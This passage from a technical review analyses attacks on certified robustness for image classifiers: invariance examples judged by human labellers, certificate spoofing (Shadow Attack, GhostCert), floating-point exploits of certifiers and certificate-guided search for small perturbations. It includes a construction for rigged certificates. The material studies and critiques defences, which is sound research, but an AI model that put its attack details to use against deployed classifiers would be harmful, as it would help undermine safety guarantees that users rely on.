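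Under the l-infinity norm, the program chooses a target digit that resembles the original (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4) and moves each pixel towards the target by at most ε.

The program does not use the classifier under attack. Human labels are expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made a single set of images and tested every classifier on it. For each attack, they automatically generated 100 examples from randomly chosen test images. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

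### Forty human judges

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. Their labels were unanimous for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Attack | Images whose human label changed |
|---|---|
| l0, automated | 55% |
| l-infinity 0.3, automated | 21% |
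| l-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity 0.4, automated | 37% |
| l-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figures of 55% and 21% are probably a little too high. For the l0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without consensus, a total of 107. The 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18, which total 100. In that paper, the judges also agreed that the automated l-infinity attack had changed the label on only 14 images, not 21. The higher figures seem to include images on which the new label received the most votes but the judges did not reach consensus.

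At a limit of 0.4, the attack by hand succeeds far more often than the automated attack, so the program finds only some of the label changes that the limit allows. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues had ten people label 500 images made by the same program. They concluded that the program's intended labels were unreliable and used the human labels instead.

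### The certified network

The certified network came from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which introduced CROWN-IBP. Their best MNIST network at a limit of 0.4 had a verified error (100% minus the certified accuracy) of 12.06%, compared with 15.01% for plain IBP. Tramèr and colleagues tested a pre-trained network with a certified accuracy of 87% at the same limit.

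On the 100 automated examples at 0.4, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time, which counts as excellent robustness under the usual scoring. However, it agreed with the human judges on only 63% of these images (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

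One would expect these percentages from a classifier that never changes its answer. The judges changed their label on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of those made by hand, so such a classifier would agree with them on the remaining 63% and 12%. The network evidently recognised almost none of the new digits.

The 12% and the certified 87% are comparable because both describe randomly chosen test images under changes of up to 0.4. They differ in that the 87% measures agreement with the original labels, while the 12% measures agreement with what people see after the change. The 12% is imprecise because it comes from only 50 images, all altered by one person. Sampling error alone allows anything from about 6% to 24%, but that whole range is far below 87%. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the network answers correctly on 87% of digits under every attack of this size.

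### Would an undefended network do better?

Half-erased grey digits might confuse any classifier, so Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended network with several robust ones on the images whose human label had changed. The table shows how often each network gave the new label. An asterisk marks attacks outside the limits that the defence was designed for.

| Classifier | l0 (55 images) | l-infinity 0.3 (21 images) | l-infinity 0.4 (37 images) |
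|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| Adversarially trained, l2 2.0 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

ABS (analysis by synthesis) compares an image with generative models of the ten digits, and Binary-ABS does so after rounding the pixels to 0 or 1. None of the robust classifiers matched the undefended one on any of the three attacks. The clearest example is Binary-ABS, which had 60% accuracy under sensitivity attacks at 0.4, among the highest reported without a proof, but correctly classified only three of the 37 invariance examples of the same size.

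The comparison is less reliable than it looks in the table. The undefended network's 33% is seven images out of 21. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network correctly classified none of the l-infinity examples and 54% of the l0 examples, slightly below the 58% for ABS. The advantage of having no defence therefore depends partly on the choice of undefended network.

A later experiment by Rauter and colleagues is consistent with the 2020 results. They tested a small convolutional network on 100 handmade examples published by Tramèr and colleagues. The network agreed with the human labels 80.0% of the time after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training at a limit of 0.3. Its accuracy on unaltered digits fell much less, from 99.9% to 96.2%. The 80.0% result also shows that a network can read many of the handmade digits without being trained to ignore such changes.

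### Varying the training limit

The classifiers in the table differ in design as well as robustness, so either could cause the errors. To isolate robustness, Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same architecture and training schedule, raising the limit of the PGD training attack from 0 to 0.4. As the limit rose, the networks agreed with people less often on the l-infinity invariance examples. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable than an undefended one. A second series, trained against l1 perturbations as a stand-in for l0, showed the same trend on the l0 examples. These results are the best evidence that robustness training itself causes the excess invariance.

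Training protects a network only up to the training limit, but the extra invariance it causes extends further. A network trained at 0.2 kept only 6% accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.3, and one trained at 0.3 kept 92% at 0.3 and 7% at 0.4. But even the network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on invariance examples of size 0.3 and above.

All of these networks were adversarially trained. The experimental evidence for certified training comes from a single network, but it also follows logically that a correct certificate with a radius above ε*(x) guarantees an error. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the effect to patterns in the training data that predict the label well and survive even large perturbations, but people don't use. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data weakened the effect without removing it.

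### Was the limit simply too large?

If ε is below ε*(x) for every image, no certified ball around a correctly classified image contains an invariance example. This partly supports the objection that the attack reveals a bad choice of ε, not a flaw in certification itself. According to that objection, nobody should certify at 0.4 if a person with an image editor can turn most digits into other digits within that limit.

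The attackers took their perturbation limit from existing research on MNIST, where 0.3 and 0.4 were standard. Zhang and colleagues reported certified results at both limits, and many researchers regarded robust classification of these digits as nearly solved.

Choosing a better limit is also hard. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, so ε*(x) varies from image to image. A limit low enough for the easiest pair still allows sensitivity errors on all the others. Lowering the limit from 0.4 to 0.3 helped a great deal, but the attacker working by hand still changed the true label of 26% of the images.

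Tramèr and colleagues also cite the networks trained at small limits, which were more vulnerable than the undefended one. This reply is weaker for certificates, because the test images contained changes of 0.3 or 0.4, well outside the region that a network trained at 0.1 is meant to protect. The training did make real errors on those images more common, but a certificate at 0.1 would not apply to them.

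MNIST is unusual too, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge. A network can ignore mid-grey strokes without losing accuracy because the training images contain so few of them. The digits are also centred and straightened, so even an endless supply of such images might never include the half-and-half shapes that the attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large limits. They argued that other datasets would show the same trade-off once networks became comparably robust on them.

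### Human labels on natural photographs

Large enough changes do alter the true labels of photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an l2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise at the same distance was barely visible. Any dataset with small objects allows this, because painting over a small object changes few pixels.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how people respond to less obvious changes. Online participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories. The experimenters designed the alterations with an adversarially trained network. At an l2 distance of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When the alteration was designed to make people see a particular category, they chose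 it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Showing the images for between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

An l2 distance of 30 corresponds to an average change of about 20 brightness levels per colour value in these images. It is ten times the radius of 3.0 at which Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 12% on ImageNet. The experiment therefore shows that modest-looking changes can alter human labels, but it does not show that certificates for photographs already extend that far.

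Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, which researchers use in practice. They then examined the 2,629 altered test images that the network misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled each one. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the three people gave it with high confidence.

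By this lenient standard, 727 of the 10,000 test images (7.3%) were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people gave them the same wrong class. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object.

The deceptive images are not invariance examples, because the network changed its prediction along with the people. Its new answer was right by the oracle's standard, but the benchmark counted it as an error. A network certified with the original label at 8/255 on one of those images could not have changed its answer, and the same people would have judged it wrong. The deceptive images make up 2.8% of the test set, so by these raters' judgement, a limit of 8/255 exceeds ε*(x) for at least that share. The true share could be higher, since the attack searched for changes that would fool the network and only incidentally found ones that fool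 people.

The estimate depends on a few raters who all worked on the project, and on photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, some of which are hard to recognise even before an attack. It also does not measure how often certified networks currently make this error. CROWN-IBP had a verified error of 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so it certified only about a third of the test images, and these may be mostly the easy ones. The problem is likely to grow as certified accuracy rises, because a network certified on every test image would also be certified on the deceptive ones.

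Other experiments on photographs suggest that robustness training can also make a network's invariances more like those of people. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that leave the response of a chosen unit in a network unchanged, and asked people to sort them into 12 categories. People recognised the images made for an l2-robust ResNet-50 more accurately than those made for an ordinary one, although the robust network's invariances didn't fully match human perception. This is compatible with the MNIST results because the images were not confined to a small ball around a photograph, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' attack depends on what happens inside such a ball.

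Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a similar pattern across 18 networks. They altered random noise until a network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting set of images occupied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set occupied about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural photographs of one class occupied about 20. The dimension of the generated set fell as robust accuracy rose, but remained far above 20 for nearly all classes even in the most robust networks. Many of the generated images look like noise to people, so the oracle would give them the garbage label. These are further cases where a classifier is confident about an input in which people recognise nothing, though they don't count as invariance examples under the 2020 definition.

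## Obtaining a large certificate for a wrong label

Certificate spoofing moves an image out of its certified ball and far enough into the region of a wrong class that the classifier certifies the wrong label. People still see the original class, unlike in an invariance attack, which changes the class they see while keeping the image inside the ball. Spoofing is possible because a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. The calculation uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works just as well for an input that an attacker has moved deep into the wrong region.

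### How far the attacker has to move the image

The four-pixel classifier shows the difference between spoofing and an ordinary attack. Changing each pixel by 0.06 turned an A with a certified l-infinity radius of 0.05 into a B with a radius of 0.01. A user who ignores predictions with small radii would ignore this one. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.1 instead, the total falls from 0.2 to −0.2, and the wrong label has a radius of 0.05, the same as the right label had before.

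Two certified balls with different labels cannot overlap, because an input in both would have two predictions. The attacker therefore has to move the image by at least the sum of the two radii, here 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. This distance always exceeds the radius certified at the original image, and a spoofing attack is practical only if people overlook changes of that size.

Under randomised smoothing, the attacker also needs the classifier to give the wrong label to far more than a majority of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, a wrong class with just over half the votes has a radius close to zero, and a radius of 1.23 requires 99.3% of the votes.

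### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, introduced certificate spoofing. Their Shadow Attack starts from the PGD attack but drops its limit on the size of the change, and instead penalises changes that people would notice. For an image x with correct label y, it searches for a change δ and a wrong label ȳ that maximise

−L(x + δ, ȳ) − λc C(δ) − λtv TV(δ) − λs Dissim(δ).

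The loss L is small when the classifier both predicts ȳ and would certify it. The other three terms are the penalties, each weighted by its own λ.

TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 has an l2 size of 5.5, and so does adding or subtracting 0.1 at random in every pixel. The random change has a large total variation and the uniform one has none, so this penalty favours smooth changes. TV does not limit the size of a uniform shift, so C penalises the average change in each colour channel. Dissim penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue, so that the attack lightens or darkens parts of the image without altering their hue. A stricter version of the attack uses one greyscale pattern for all three channels.

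To attack a smoothed classifier, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged the loss over 400 noisy copies of the altered image and took 300 gradient steps. On images for which the classifier did not abstain, the colour version of the attack always found an adversarial example, and the greyscale version did so 98.5% of the time. In their opening ImageNet example, the classifier mislabelled the altered image with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. By the rule above, the change must have had an l2 size of at least 0.37. In another example, the classifier certified an altered image of a black swan as a hook.

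The averages are less uniform than these examples suggest.

| Dataset | σ | Mean radius, unaltered images | Mean radius, Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

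Ghiasi and colleagues write that their spoofed radii are larger on average than the natural ones. This is true at every noise level on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is 0.01. At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, a user who rejected images with small radii would reject more of the attacker's images than genuine ones. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because, to save computing time, it tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each image.

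The attack on bound-based defences targeted CROWN-IBP networks on CIFAR-10. It searched for an image whose worst-case bound still favoured the wrong class, using as its loss the same bound that the network's training minimises, computed for the wrong label. At an l-infinity limit of 2/255, the networks certified the right label on 42–46% of unaltered images, depending on network size, and a wrong label on 46–50% of attacked ones. At 8/255, the figures were 28–29% and about 33%. (The paper's text says that about 15% of the attacked images were certified at 2/255, which doesn't match its table.) An attack on the ordinary loss alone had failure rates about 50% higher, so crossing the decision boundary is not enough to obtain a certificate.

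If an attacker altered every image, these networks would issue certificates about as often as they do on clean data, but every certificate would be for a wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues show sample images to support the claim that the changes are hard to notice, but they did not test this on people.

### GhostCert

Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether spoofing needs such large changes. Their attack, GhostCert, alters only some regions of the image and keeps the total change within a fixed l2 limit.

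To choose the regions, GhostCert divides the image into segments along its natural outlines using the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, and discards segments of 300 pixels or fewer. It then computes a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributes to the classifier's decision. It scores each segment by its overlap with the salient areas, treats everything outside the segments as one more region to score, and keeps the five highest-scoring regions. It then runs a PGD-style search over noisy copies of the image. After each step, it rescales the change to fit the budget and erases any part of it outside the chosen regions.

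Confining the change rules out many search directions and lets its edges line up with edges already in the picture. The fixed budget also changes the search. Vo and colleagues argue that small solutions are hard to find with the Shadow Attack because it instead has to balance attack strength against three penalties at once.

The GhostCert paper's ablation tests, on only 20 images, suggest that the choice of regions matters mainly when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Against a smoothed ensemble at σ = 0.5 with a budget of 10, GhostCert obtained a certificate for the chosen label on 30% of images, compared with 5% when the mask selected half the pixels at random. When any wrong label would do, both versions succeeded on 90% of images, while a version using five segments chosen without regard to saliency succeeded on 45%.

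### Three defences on ImageNet

Vo and colleagues tested three defences, each on 100 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly:

- a smoothed ResNet-50, as in Cohen and colleagues' work
- a smoothed ensemble, which averages the scores of three ResNet-50 networks trained to give consistent answers on noisy images
- DensePure, which removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) before a large transformer classifies it.

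They also ran the Shadow Attack on the same defences, both in its original form and limited to GhostCert's l2 budgets of 2 to 10. The limited version gives the fairer comparison, because the original was not designed to minimise l2 size. GhostCert succeeded more often than both versions against the single network and the ensemble at all three noise levels.

| Measure | Shadow Attack | GhostCert |
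|---|---|---|
| Image with original radius 0.40: l2 change, spoofed radius | 13.28, 1.14 | 4, 1.23 |
| Image with original radius 0.58: l2 change, spoofed radius | 12.94, 1.23 | 6, 1.23 |
| Ensemble, σ = 0.25, any wrong label | up to about 40% | about 100% |
| Ensemble, σ = 0.25, chosen wrong label | just over 20% | over 80% |
| DensePure, σ = 0.25, any wrong label | 30–65% | 30–100%, depending on budget |

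On a standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 change of 4 would be under 3 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly, and a change of 13.28 would be about 9. GhostCert concentrates its change, so the altered regions differ by more than that. Its changes are also well above the theoretical minimum, which is the sum of the two radii. For the image with an original radius of 0.40, that sum is 1.63, and GhostCert's change was more than twice that. Unlike some other attacks, GhostCert does not use the radius certified at the original image to find a smaller change.

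The repeated 1.23 is the largest radius the procedure can certify at σ = 0.5. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, which limits the radius to about 2.46σ. If σ was 0.5 for these images, every noisy copy received the wrong label. More copies would have raised the limit and might have shown a difference between the two attacks on the second image, where they tie.

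GhostCert's average radii were close to or above those of the original images on the single network, and on the ensemble at σ = 0.5. On the ensemble at σ = 1.0, every attack's radii were below those of the originals. On DensePure, GhostCert's radii were similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller, so its advantage there is a higher success rate. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

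The success rates for "any wrong label" may overstate the amount of spoofing. The main text defines success in this setting as misclassification, but the appendix by Vo and colleagues counts every image not certified with its original label, which would include abstentions. Abstentions can be common. When the attacker wanted a chosen label from the single network at σ = 0.5 with a budget of 2, 84% of the attacks ended in an abstention. The rates for a chosen label don't have this problem, because they count only images certified with that label.

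In the user study, paid online workers saw pairs of attacked images, one from GhostCert and one from the Shadow Attack, and chose the one that looked more natural. They preferred GhostCert's image 74% of the time at a budget of 2, 69% at 4, and about 60% at 6, 8 and 10, where chance would give 50%. This supports the claim that GhostCert's images look more natural than the Shadow Attack's, especially at small budgets. But the study doesn't show whether people would notice that an image had been altered, so it doesn't justify the paper's use of the word "imperceptible".

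### What a spoofed certificate proves

Suppose a user receives the black swan with the label "hook" and a certified radius of 0.24. The certificate proves that the classifier also labels every image within 0.24 of this one "hook", so nobody can have produced this image by changing a correctly labelled swan by less than 0.24. The attacker did change the original by more than that. Both Ghiasi and colleagues and Vo and colleagues say explicitly that the certificates remain correct.

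Neither attack breaks a certified defence by its designers' own standard. But a user sees only the received image, its label and its radius, and can't check how far the image is from the original, which only the attacker has. A user who takes a large radius as a sign that the label is right, or that nobody has tampered with the image, can therefore be misled. People disagree about how useful a certificate is for security if it can't be relied on in this way.

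Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that certificates are "not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy". Their results support the claim about accuracy, but the claim about robustness is harder to defend because the wrong prediction is robust. No change to the image smaller than the certified radius can correct it.

### When the certificate itself is false

Floating-point attacks contradict the certificate, because rounding can make the computed radius larger than the true one. To find an input between the two radii, Jin and colleagues first found the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary. For linear classifiers, they moved the image by exactly the computed radius in that direction, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point numbers. On one MNIST image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925. A slightly smaller change, of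 333.6087764918924, turned the predicted 1 into a 0.

Jin and colleagues trained 45 linear classifiers on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. When they measured the size of the change to an image with ordinary software, the attack succeeded at least once against 44 of the classifiers, on up to 23.24% of images. When they used a guaranteed upper bound on the size instead, it succeeded against 11, on at most 0.16% of images. They used only the ordinary measurement for neural networks, so some of the violations behind their 15% success rate on those networks may lie just outside the true ball. They attacked unmodified test images, whereas Jia and Rinard, in the earlier *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), first adjusted an image's brightness and found the violation around the adjusted image.

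Jin and colleagues' result for randomised smoothing is doubtful. They report success on up to 21.11% of MNIST images, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce it. Voráček and Hein point out that a vote over a limited number of noisy copies can go wrong by chance, so an attacker who tries many candidates will eventually find one for which it does. Jin and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. At the noise level with the highest success rate, using 10,000 copies instead of 100 reduced the rate from 21.11% to 4.79%, and the rate fell at every other noise level too.

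Voráček and Hein constructed a smoothed classifier with a false certificate. Its base classifier takes a single number x, subtracts a constant a, adds a back, and checks whether the result is exactly x. In exact arithmetic, every x would pass. On a computer, noisy copies of a nearly always pass, while other numbers often lose their last digits and fail. With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, practically every noisy copy of a passed, so the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier puts 0 in the other class, even though 0 is 0.82 from a and therefore inside the certified radius.

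They extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two groups of classes. The resulting classifier labelled all of them correctly and certified them at an l2 radius of 3, yet each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with a normal network to obtain excellent certificates on a test set it knows in advance. Their remedy rounds the noisy images to a fixed grid and draws the rounded values directly, using integers. This increases the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Certified accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary networks they tested, so they found no sign that the old procedure had been seriously wrong for networks that weren't rigged.

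Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that careful rounding inside the certifier is not enough. The order of additions can change a result: in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász et al. built networks that detect features of the machine, such as this order, and switch to wrong predictions there. Every certifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. The certificate then holds for the network as a mathematical function but not for the program that people run. Certifying in exact arithmetic would not help unless the deployed network used exact arithmetic too.

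Better arithmetic can in principle prevent all these failures, but it has no effect on spoofing, which does not depend on rounding errors.

### Moved boundaries or the meaning of a certificate

Spoofing can work even when training hasn't moved the decision boundary. The four-pixel classifier wasn't trained for robustness, yet its certificate for the wrong label is as strong as its certificate for the right one. Any classifier that can certify inputs of two classes has a certified region of the wrong class, and an attacker can exploit it if an inconspicuous change to the input can reach that region. The floating-point attacks depend even less on training, since they work on ordinary linear classifiers.

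Certified training affects how large a spoofed certificate can be. Without it, CROWN-IBP could certify few inputs, whether or not they came from an attacker. Training moves the decision boundaries away from the images of each class. This leaves an attacker more room inside the wrong class, but it also increases the distance from the starting image to the boundary. Training could therefore make spoofed certificates larger or smaller overall.

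Two results suggest that training plays a limited part in whether these attacks succeed against smoothed classifiers. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training, at σ = 0.5. Adversarial training raised the mean radius on unaltered images from 0.47 to 0.60, which they attribute to excessive invariance, but the mean spoofed radius was 0.65 with or without adversarial training. In the second result, GhostCert succeeded against DensePure. Vo and colleagues note that defences of this kind put a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. The denoiser and the vote over noisy copies still help to determine where the final boundary lies.

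Neither paper isolates the effect of training. Doing so would require training a series of networks at increasing limits and measuring, for each network, the smallest change that gives a wrong label a certificate of a given radius.

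## Using certificates to find smaller perturbations

An attacker who wants a spoofed certificate has to push the image deep into the region of a wrong class. An attacker who only wants a wrong label would rather stop just past the boundary, because people are less likely to notice a smaller change. Cullen and colleagues' Certification Aware Attack looks for these smaller changes by computing a certificate at every step of its search and using it to set the size of the next step.

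### The search on a line

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, the original image is at 0, and the prediction changes at 1.0. The certified radius at 0 is 0.6, less than the true distance to the boundary, as certified radii usually are. The attacker doesn't know where the boundary is, but the certificate proves that it isn't between 0 and 0.6. An attack that moved in steps of 0.1 would waste its first five steps inside that range, while an attacker who uses the certificate can jump straight to 0.65.

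The prediction at 0.65 is still the original one. If the certified radius there is 0.2, the boundary can't be below 0.85, so the next step goes past 0.85. Suppose a later step lands at 1.3, where the label is wrong and the certified radius is also 0.2. (A real attack would usually overshoot by less.) Every point between 1.1 and 1.3 must then get the wrong label too, so the attacker can safely move back to just above 1.1. Another certificate there, with a radius of perhaps 0.07, allows a further move to about 1.03.

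As in spoofing, the perturbation has to be at least as large as the two radii combined. This attacker wants the second radius close to zero instead of large. But Cullen and colleagues require a "confident" adversarial example, one that still has some certified radius, because an operator might inspect an input that has none.

### The two stages on an image

An image has thousands of dimensions, so the attack also needs a direction. Against a smoothed classifier, it moves in the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up. The step is slightly longer than the certified radius, by 1% to 10% in the settings Cullen and colleagues tried. The attack also keeps all its earlier certificates. If its path turns back towards a ball it has already ruled out, a binary search finds the shortest step that clears every such ball. Fixed upper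 and lower limits on the step size keep the attack from overshooting or becoming very slow.

Once the prediction changes, the attack moves straight toward the original image while staying inside the certified balls of the adversarial points it has found. If the wrong class's lead is too small to certify, the attack takes small steps that increase that lead.

This second stage keeps the first wrong class the attack reaches, although another might be closer to the original. Cullen and colleagues expected this drawback to matter most on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, but they argue that the faster search more than makes up for it.

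The procedure does not depend on how the defender placed the boundary. It does not need a gap or bend in the boundary, or a flat region around it. It would even work on a network not trained for robustness, if a certifier could produce useful radii for that network. The only other requirement, which applies to all adversarial examples, is that the classifier's boundary be closer to the image than the point at which people would see a different class.

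### Results on three datasets

Cullen and colleagues attacked smoothed ResNet-18 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with σ at 0.5 and 1.0. They compared their attack with four others. The closest competitor was a version of PGD that follows the gradient without being confined to a fixed ball. For each of the main attacks, they tried a range of settings. Among the settings that succeeded on at least 90% of images, they kept the one whose perturbations exceeded the certified radius by the smallest percentage. If no setting reached 90%, they kept the one with the highest success rate.

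Each cell of the table lists the figure for the Certification Aware Attack first, then the one for PGD. "Excess" is the median percentage by which the perturbation exceeds the radius certified at the original image. "Smallest" is the share of images on which the attack found the smallest perturbation of all the attacks tested.

| Dataset, σ | Success | Median l2 size | Excess | Smallest | Seconds |
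|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 82% / 96% | 73% / 19% | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 90% / 123% | 97% / 3% | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 56% / 72% | 87% / 4% | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 56% / 77% | 92% / 3% | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 127% / 211% | 84% / 13% | 4.49 / 51.46 |
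| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 157% / 188% | 63% / 35% | 5.21 / 50.49 |

The CIFAR-10 results are the easiest to interpret because the success rates are nearly equal. At σ = 0.5 the median perturbation is 10% smaller than PGD's, and the attack takes about a quarter of the time. The size difference would be hard to see. Spread evenly over an image, an l2 change of 0.83 alters each colour value by 3.8 brightness levels, and a change of 0.92 alters it by 4.2. Cullen and colleagues treat size as a stand-in for the chance of detection and show a few sample images, but did not test whether people or detectors respond to the difference.

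On ImageNet the medians of 1.14 and 2.05 show a much larger advantage, but they may overstate it because each covers only the images on which that attack succeeded. The Certification Aware Attack failed on 37% of the images and PGD on 18%. If the failures were mostly images that need a large perturbation, leaving them out lowers the median. The effect could be severe at σ = 1.0, where the attack succeeded on only 52% of the images. If failures were counted as infinitely large perturbations, the median over all images would be close to the largest perturbation with which the attack succeeded.

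The image-by-image comparison in the "Smallest" column avoids part of this problem, but the figures for ImageNet are uncertain. For σ = 1.0, the share is 54% in the paper's text and 63% in its table. If both success rates refer to the same images, a share of all the images that PGD fooled could be at most 52/91, or 57%, so the 63% must have been calculated differently. It seems to cover only images on which all the attacks succeeded, as the paper's formula appears to specify. The 54% is possible under either way of counting.

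Cullen and colleagues also compared the attacks at equal success rates, which is fairer than comparing medians. Their attack stayed closer to the certified radius than PGD at every success rate it could reach, but it could not match PGD's highest rates and fell well short of them on ImageNet. They suggest larger steps might help there. They tuned PGD for ImageNet on only 50 images, compared with the 500 they aimed for elsewhere, because each attack took so long.

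The other attacks did too badly to be informative. The Carlini–Wagner attack explicitly searches for small perturbations, yet its median perturbation on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 was 33.22, about 16 times PGD's. It probably had poor settings or was badly suited to smoothed classifiers, since it finds nearly optimal perturbations on small undefended networks.

### How much the certificate contributes

Besides using certificates, the Certification Aware Attack has a second stage, absent from the PGD attack in this comparison, that brings the image back towards the original. An attacker could get much of the same benefit without certificates. After any successful attack, a binary search along the line between the original and the adversarial image finds a point where the prediction changes. In the example on a line, it would test 0.65, then 0.975, then 1.1375, and close in on 1.0 within a few more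 steps. Cullen and colleagues don't report a comparison with PGD followed by such a search, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the certificates.

Another of their experiments suggests that the attack does not depend heavily on exact radii. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier smoothed at σ = 1.0 but gave the attack wrong values of σ, so that every radius it calculated was too large or too small. For guesses between about 0.6 and 1.4, the average perturbation size hardly changed, and overestimating σ by 50% could reduce it. An inflated radius is not a valid guarantee, but it still provides a sensible step length, and the attack checks the prediction after every step anyway.

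The attack did worse when the certificates were weak. Cullen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment on ResNet-110 networks trained with MACER, which rewards large certified radii. The radii were about ten times smaller than in the main experiment, although MACER is supposed to raise them by 10–20%. As σ rose from 0.25 to 1.0, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 59%, while PGD's never fell below 95%. The median size of the attack's successful perturbations was still smaller than PGD's. Cullen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the limited range of settings. The tiny radii may also have slowed the attack's search, because they let it skip very little.

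The only evidence for defences other than smoothing comes from one small MNIST network certified with interval bound propagation. It had two convolutional and two linear layers, about the most for which the bounds were practical to compute. The attack again found smaller perturbations than PGD, but Cullen and colleagues did not fully tune either attack. They conclude that such attacks should be considered for every certification method. An attack can skip the region ruled out by any sound certificate, but how much this helps is almost unknown outside smoothing.

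### What the attacker needs to know

Cullen and colleagues assume that someone attacking a smoothed classifier knows σ and can compute gradients through the vote. A raw vote count has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually changes none of the copies' labels, so they replaced each copy's hard choice of class with the Gumbel softmax, a smooth approximation to a random choice. This makes the attack easier, although they point out that an attacker could instead estimate the gradients or train a substitute model. An attacker facing interval bound propagation has full access to gradients, predictions and certificates.

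White-box assumptions of this kind are standard in the field and realistic for a model with public weights. But they make it irrelevant whether certificates are published, because certification algorithms are public and anyone who has the weights and σ can calculate the radius at any input. The warning against releasing certificates matters only when the attacker lacks the weights and queries the model through a service that returns a label and a radius. Cullen and colleagues did not test that case directly, since the attacker in their experiment with a guessed σ still had access to the model.

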